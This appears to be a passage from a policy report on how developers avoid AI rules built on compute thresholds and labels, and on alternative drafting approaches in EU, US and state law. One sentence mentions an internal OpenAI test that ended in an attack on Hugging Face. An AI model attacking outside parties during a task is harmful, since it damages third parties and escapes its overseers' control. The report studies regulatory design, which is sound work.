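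Auditors also can't settle what the law means. For example, a court would have to decide whether California's threshold counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, and the attorney general would have to bring the case.

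## Which ways of drafting have resisted gaming, and at what cost?

Narrow fixes have done fairly well against known tricks. EPA's replacement clause adds together the time that successive turbines spend on one job, the EU and the two states add up the stages of training, and the 2023 chip rule's density test removed the advantage of splitting one large chip into a few smaller ones. But Nvidia then built the H20 with fast links and memory, which the Bureau of Industry and Security wasn't limiting. So lawmakers have also tried broader wording, meant to cover tricks that nobody has used yet.

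### A presumption backed by designation

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model above the threshold of 10^25 operations, but a model below it still qualifies if tests show it has such capabilities or if the Commission designates it.

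A developer gains less by stopping just short of the compute threshold in the EU than in California. A model trained with slightly under 10^26 operations is certainly outside California's SB 53. In the EU, the provider of a model above 10^25 operations has to show that it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category, and below that threshold the Commission has to show that the model does. The Commission can therefore still reach models redesigned to stay under the threshold, including strong distilled models whose own training took little compute.

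The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (which it may infer from cost, time or energy use) and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Designation doesn't depend on any single number, so a provider can't safely rely on keeping its model under one threshold to avoid it.

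Article 52 also protects providers from a crude threshold by letting them argue, when they notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, officials will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's capabilities. If they reject the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the condition, so a provider can't delay the classification with a weak argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

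OpenAI defended GPT-4.1 by saying that the company had a stronger model, which would be a natural rebuttal under these rules. But here the Commission would judge the argument, and it would compare GPT-4.1 with the most advanced models on the market.

All of this is almost untested. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

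Designation also requires staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the evaluation unit. That is two or three people per model if the law covers 15 models, and fewer than one if it covers 50. In November, civil society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

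Developers can also game test results, or at least score them in convenient ways. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, assuming that a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. If a model completed 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refused 30 and failed 30, OpenAI's method would give it 70%. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report 40%, and the model might look too weak to designate.

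Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in development where such judgments arise. Providers would have to report their decision at each point but could still decide as they liked. This would make convenient choices easier to spot, though it relies on the Office having time to read the answers.

### Who changes the number?

The Commission must also keep the threshold current. Under Article 51, it "shall" amend the number through delegated acts, which are rules it can make without a new law, but only "when necessary", which leaves the timing to the Commission. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and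 EU governments had urged an update. The official text of July 27 still set the threshold at 10^25.

Some of the delay may come from the difficulty that the threshold could reasonably move in either direction. If the law is meant to cover the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the compute that developers use, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 at the end of 2023 would rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 after three years. If the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Halving it every nine months over the same three years, the rate in research cited by *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, would bring it down to about 6 × 10^23, at least 1,000 times lower than under the first aim.

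Erben and colleagues prefer the first approach, with regular increases that keep the law focused on the top 10 to 20 models. They describe two ways it could fail:

- Developers could stop enlarging their base models and improve them through later training that takes little compute. Raising the threshold would then release the models that were improving, and lowering it far enough to cover them would cover a great many harmless ones.
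- Algorithms could improve faster than compute grows, so that the threshold had to come down. The law might then need a cut-off date to avoid covering old models.

In 2025 they saw no sign of the first, although the gains from reasoning training look like a step toward it.

A duty to update thresholds works best when one agency can act alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its chip limits after a year. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from January 2027, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, but SB 53 provides only for yearly recommendations to the legislature. The drawback of an easily changed threshold is that developers can't plan around it and will lobby over every revision.

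### A threshold that follows the largest model

Lawmakers could avoid repeated updates by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares this kind of threshold with a fixed one. In its example of a relative rule, the regulator finds the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, and the law then covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

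They forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Under the relative rule, the median is 14 to 16 models a year. That comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because the 165 is a running total and the 14 to 16 are new models in a single year. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives a fairer comparison:

| Year | Total above 10^25 at year's end | New above 10^25 (approximate) | New within a factor of ten of the largest |
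|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 15 |

In 2028, a fixed threshold would cover about three times as many new models as a relative one. The total number of models covered still matters if providers have continuing duties for old models, as they do in the EU.

The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which Kumar and Manning assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. They then assume that 40% of the compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of that share. They divide the rest among models of other sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when developers spent roughly 90%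 of training compute on models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The relative count stays flat because the largest run grows along with the total.

These assumptions have held up reasonably well so far, but the checks are weak. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, close to Epoch AI's count of 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. Their ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had used data from those years to build the forecasting model.

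Epoch AI's count had reached about 30 by mid-April 2025, after six new models in two months. At that pace the total would have been about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the range of 32 to 64. Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens more would soon cross the threshold also fits the forecast of 32 new models in 2026. There seems to be no reliable public count for late 2026. Erben and colleagues' own forecasts for dates up to August 2026 are very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

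None of these figures is a count of the models the EU must supervise. Some models are available only in China, image generators may fall outside the Act, and the database covers only notable released models. Companies that modify someone else's model could add to the number.

The forecast also shows that a single update would reduce the total only temporarily. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would cut the median total at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, but it would rise to 81 by the end of 2028.

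No law uses a relative threshold yet, so nobody knows how developers would respond. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, they could still stop just short of it. They would also depend on a rival's figures, which the rival may not publish. If the largest run stayed secret, the threshold would be too low and the law would cover too many models, which is the safer mistake. A more serious problem arises when the frontier jumps. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If one lab then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold for the next period rises to 5 × 10^26. A rival that trains a model with 4 × 10^26 in that period has no duties, though a few months earlier the same model would have been among the most closely watched. Kumar and Manning say the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends on whether danger comes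 from a model's absolute compute or from its place relative to the frontier. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the absolute level seems to matter more.

### Equivalent performance

A rule can also cover models expected to perform as well as one trained at the compute threshold. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also, as Pistillo and Villalobos record, any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The draft would have used common benchmarks to compare performance. Legislators dropped the clause, and the final bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million cost test.

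The clause dealt with redesigned training better than any rule for counting compute could. A developer that used distillation or a more efficient algorithm to reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute would still have been covered, and the law didn't have to list either technique. The phrase "in 2024" also fixed the standard, so the most capable models would not have lost coverage just because better ones appeared.

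But fixing performance at the 2024 level means the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. If algorithms double the value of compute every nine months, a developer would need only about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, and about 10^24 by mid-2029. The clause would have reached smaller and smaller developers every year, whereas Erben and colleagues recommend updating thresholds upward.

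The benchmark test would also have been hard to apply because a developer has to know before training whether the law covers it, and benchmark scores are available only afterwards. The phrase "reasonably be expected" addresses this by requiring a forecast, but developers could honestly disagree about the forecast, and one that wanted to avoid the law could choose the benchmarks on which its model would look weakest.

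The closest thing to a test of drafting by comparison is the April 2025 notice to Nvidia, which covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. It lasted about three months, until the government changed its policy. Comparing chips is much easier than comparing models, though, because a chip's memory speed is listed on its data sheet.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Coverage would depend on a fact about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development.

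Under such a rule, a developer would have the same duties however it described its models, so it wouldn't matter whether it had trained one model or two, whether reinforcement learning counted, or whether a public launch was really a "preview". The duties could also cover activity inside the company, such as OpenAI's internal test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face.

Companies game size-based rules, as the French firms at 49 employees and the Finnish payroll tax show. The temptation should be smaller under an AI rule based on research spending. A French firm had to give up only a worker or two, on paper, to avoid a set of costly duties. Suppose an AI rule applied above $1 billion in research spending and compliance cost $10 million. A lab spending $1.2 billion would be unlikely to cut a sixth of its research to save $10 million. It might instead move $300 million of research into a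 separate company. A rule that adds up affiliates' spending would cover that if it defined control, but California and New York leave the word undefined.

A company rule can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took roughly 3 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at $2 an hour, although the company surely spent much more on the research behind it. A developer that learned from other people's research and spent little beyond its final run might fall below a spending threshold set high enough to spare ordinary firms. A company rule can also burden a large firm whose models are harmless, though lawmakers can address this by making the duties depend on the risks the firm finds.

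California's duties for large frontier developers apply only when a developer passes both a compute threshold for its model and a revenue threshold for the company. No company is known to have restructured to avoid these duties.

### General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax authorities have long dealt with this problem. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory, who owned a company that held valuable shares, created a second company, moved the shares into it and closed it six days later. On paper this was a corporate reorganization, which was taxed lightly. In 1935 the US Supreme Court agreed that she had followed the statute's literal terms but held that the arrangement was not a reorganization, because it had no business purpose. Congress wrote a version of this doctrine into law in 2010. A transaction must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from the tax saving, and the taxpayer must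 have a substantial purpose other than that saving. The penalty for failing this test is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts.

Other countries have put general anti-avoidance rules in their statutes, with uneven results. Canada adopted one in 1988. In 2005 its Supreme Court let a bank keep the tax deductions from buying $120 million of trailers and leasing them back to the seller, holding that the arrangement did not clearly abuse the provisions the bank had used. Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024 with a broader purpose test and a penalty. Britain's rule, from 2013, applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and an independent panel gives an opinion before the tax authority uses it. These limits protect ordinary tax planning but leave much aggressive planning alone.

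Purpose tests catch artificial arrangements but struggle with anything that has a plausible commercial reason. In AI, such a test would work well against a developer that split one training run into two jobs for no engineering reason. It would do little about distillation or reasoning training, which developers use because they make models cheaper or better. Nvidia's A800 would be harder to judge. Slowing the chip's links did nothing for customers, so the purpose was plainly to get under the limit, but the Bureau had published that limit.

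There would also have been a dispute over Mississippi's turbines. Trailers let xAI install power quickly, which is a real business reason for using them, but the speed was valuable mainly because the trailers also avoided the wait for a permit.

EPA's clauses against concealing violations and dividing a plant among nominal owners are narrower than a general anti-avoidance clause. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not appear to contain a general clause, though New York's reference to persons "acting in concert" comes closest to one.

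### Restrictions on named models

The US government has come closest to doing without a definition. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for a voluntary oversight scheme. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't design a model to score just under the cutoff.

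Ten days later the government restricted Anthropic's models without waiting for the scheme. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that the models returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

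The restriction resisted gaming because it applied to Fable 5 by name. Anthropic could not have escaped it by recounting its compute or calling the product a preview. It was the same tool as the letters to Nvidia, and it took effect at once.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", while noting that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The administration had been in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and some people suspected that the restriction was a punishment. There were no published criteria to check that suspicion against. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that a supposedly voluntary order had created involuntary preapproval. Lawfare's analysis likewise calls it a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing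 requirement.

The rules have remained unpublished since. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for "covered frontier models" but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the government was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria".

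The EU can also designate individual models, but the Commission has to work from published criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment, and a court can review the decision. These limits slow the Commission down, but they also let a developer learn why it was covered and whether it can do anything about it.

### Lists of dangerous traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Defining systems by what they can do removes the incentive to use less compute to avoid the rule. But Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*).

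Defining systems by their abilities carries that risk. Definitions meant for feared future systems, such as those that can improve AI or act without supervision, often cover weaker current ones to some degree, because companies already use models to write the code for new models. A drafter can add "substantially" or "without human control" to spare existing products, but developers can dispute these qualifiers. A developer could keep a person nominally in charge and say that the model was not acting alone. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would still have to specify how much human involvement is enough. The bill has not become law, so both the complaint and the gaming remain hypothetical.

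### Three federal proposals

Congress was considering three broader proposals in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which matters because ARI counts three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks. The proposals differ in how much would depend on the category a model falls into:

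| Proposal | What the classification would decide | Where gaming would be most tempting |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | who faces evaluation and possible blocking, with no binding federal safety standards | modest, since the duties are lighter |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | which advanced models need approval before release | calling a model less than advanced, or a launch less than a release |
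| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | which companies host government evaluators and may face limits on capability growth | the definition of a covered company or model |

The MONITOR Act would depend most on a single moment. A developer that has to wait for approval has the same reason to relabel as xAI had with its turbines, which is to save months. It could argue that a release is only "experimental," as Google did with Gemini.

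The SAFE AI draft depends less on how a developer labels a launch, since evaluators inside the company would see models before that decision. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Because liability follows from harm that has already happened, a favorable label would do little to protect the developer, unless the draft limits liability to a defined class of models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it would grow by a factor of 8 to 11 in that time, so any fixed compute number in the text would be out of date when the measures began.

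### The case against broad wording

Every broad approach makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law covers it. Nvidia's charge on unsold H20s shows how expensive that uncertainty can be. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the American interventions in June as a "shadow AI policy" that never spells out its rules. Companies that don't know where the limit is may hold back useful products as well as dangerous ones.

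The uncertainty is hardest on small developers. A large lab can hire lawyers, call officials and run extra tests. A company of twenty people that fine-tunes an open model may not be able to tell whether its model performs like a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and a wrong guess could ruin the company. Precise thresholds have faults, but they make it easier for such a company to know whether a rule applies to it.

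Broad discretion can also help the companies it is meant to control. An official who can use judgment to bring a model under a rule can usually exempt one the same way, so a company with friends in government may prefer discretion to a numerical threshold. Mississippi's regulator used its judgment to exempt xAI's turbines, and Washington did so to license H200 exports to China. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues more broadly that the administration governs through executive discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process.

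Kaplow argued that precise rules suit questions that many people face often, because lawmakers only have to draft the rule once, and that open standards suit situations that are rare or very different from one another. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 15 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest. Officials could decide those individually, but not the tens of thousands of modified models that people share online. So case-by-case judgment makes more sense for the largest models, provided officials publish their criteria and reasons, and a fixed exemption makes more sense for the rest.

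### The approaches compared

| Approach | Form of gaming it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific clauses (adding up replacement time or training stages) | recounting | no known evasion of the current AI or turbine clauses, all of them recent | each one covers a trick that drafters already know |
| Presumption plus designation | redesign and recounting near the threshold | untested, with no public designation by early December 2026 | needs expert staff, and leaves developers below the threshold less certain |
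| Updating duty | redesign as methods improve | EU number unchanged, US chip limits rewritten after a year | lobbying at each revision, and no agreement on which way to move |
| Threshold relative to the largest run | redesign around an outdated number | untested, with forecasts only | capable models drop out when the frontier jumps |
| Performance equivalence | redesign, including distillation | dropped from SB 1047, while similar wording for the H20 worked until policy changed | hard to predict, and reaches smaller developers every year |
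| Regulating the company | recounting of runs and relabelling of releases | firms gamed size thresholds in France, and no known case under California's mixed test | misses small developers with dangerous models |
| General anti-avoidance clause | artificial arrangements of any kind | mixed in tax law, untested for AI models | lawsuits over purpose, and weak where a business reason exists |
| Restrictions on named models | all three forms | effective at once in June 2026, lifted within three weeks | no published criteria, and officials can exempt as freely as they restrict |
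| Lists of dangerous traits | redesign and recounting | untested, in a bill only | may cover existing products, and traits are hard to measure |
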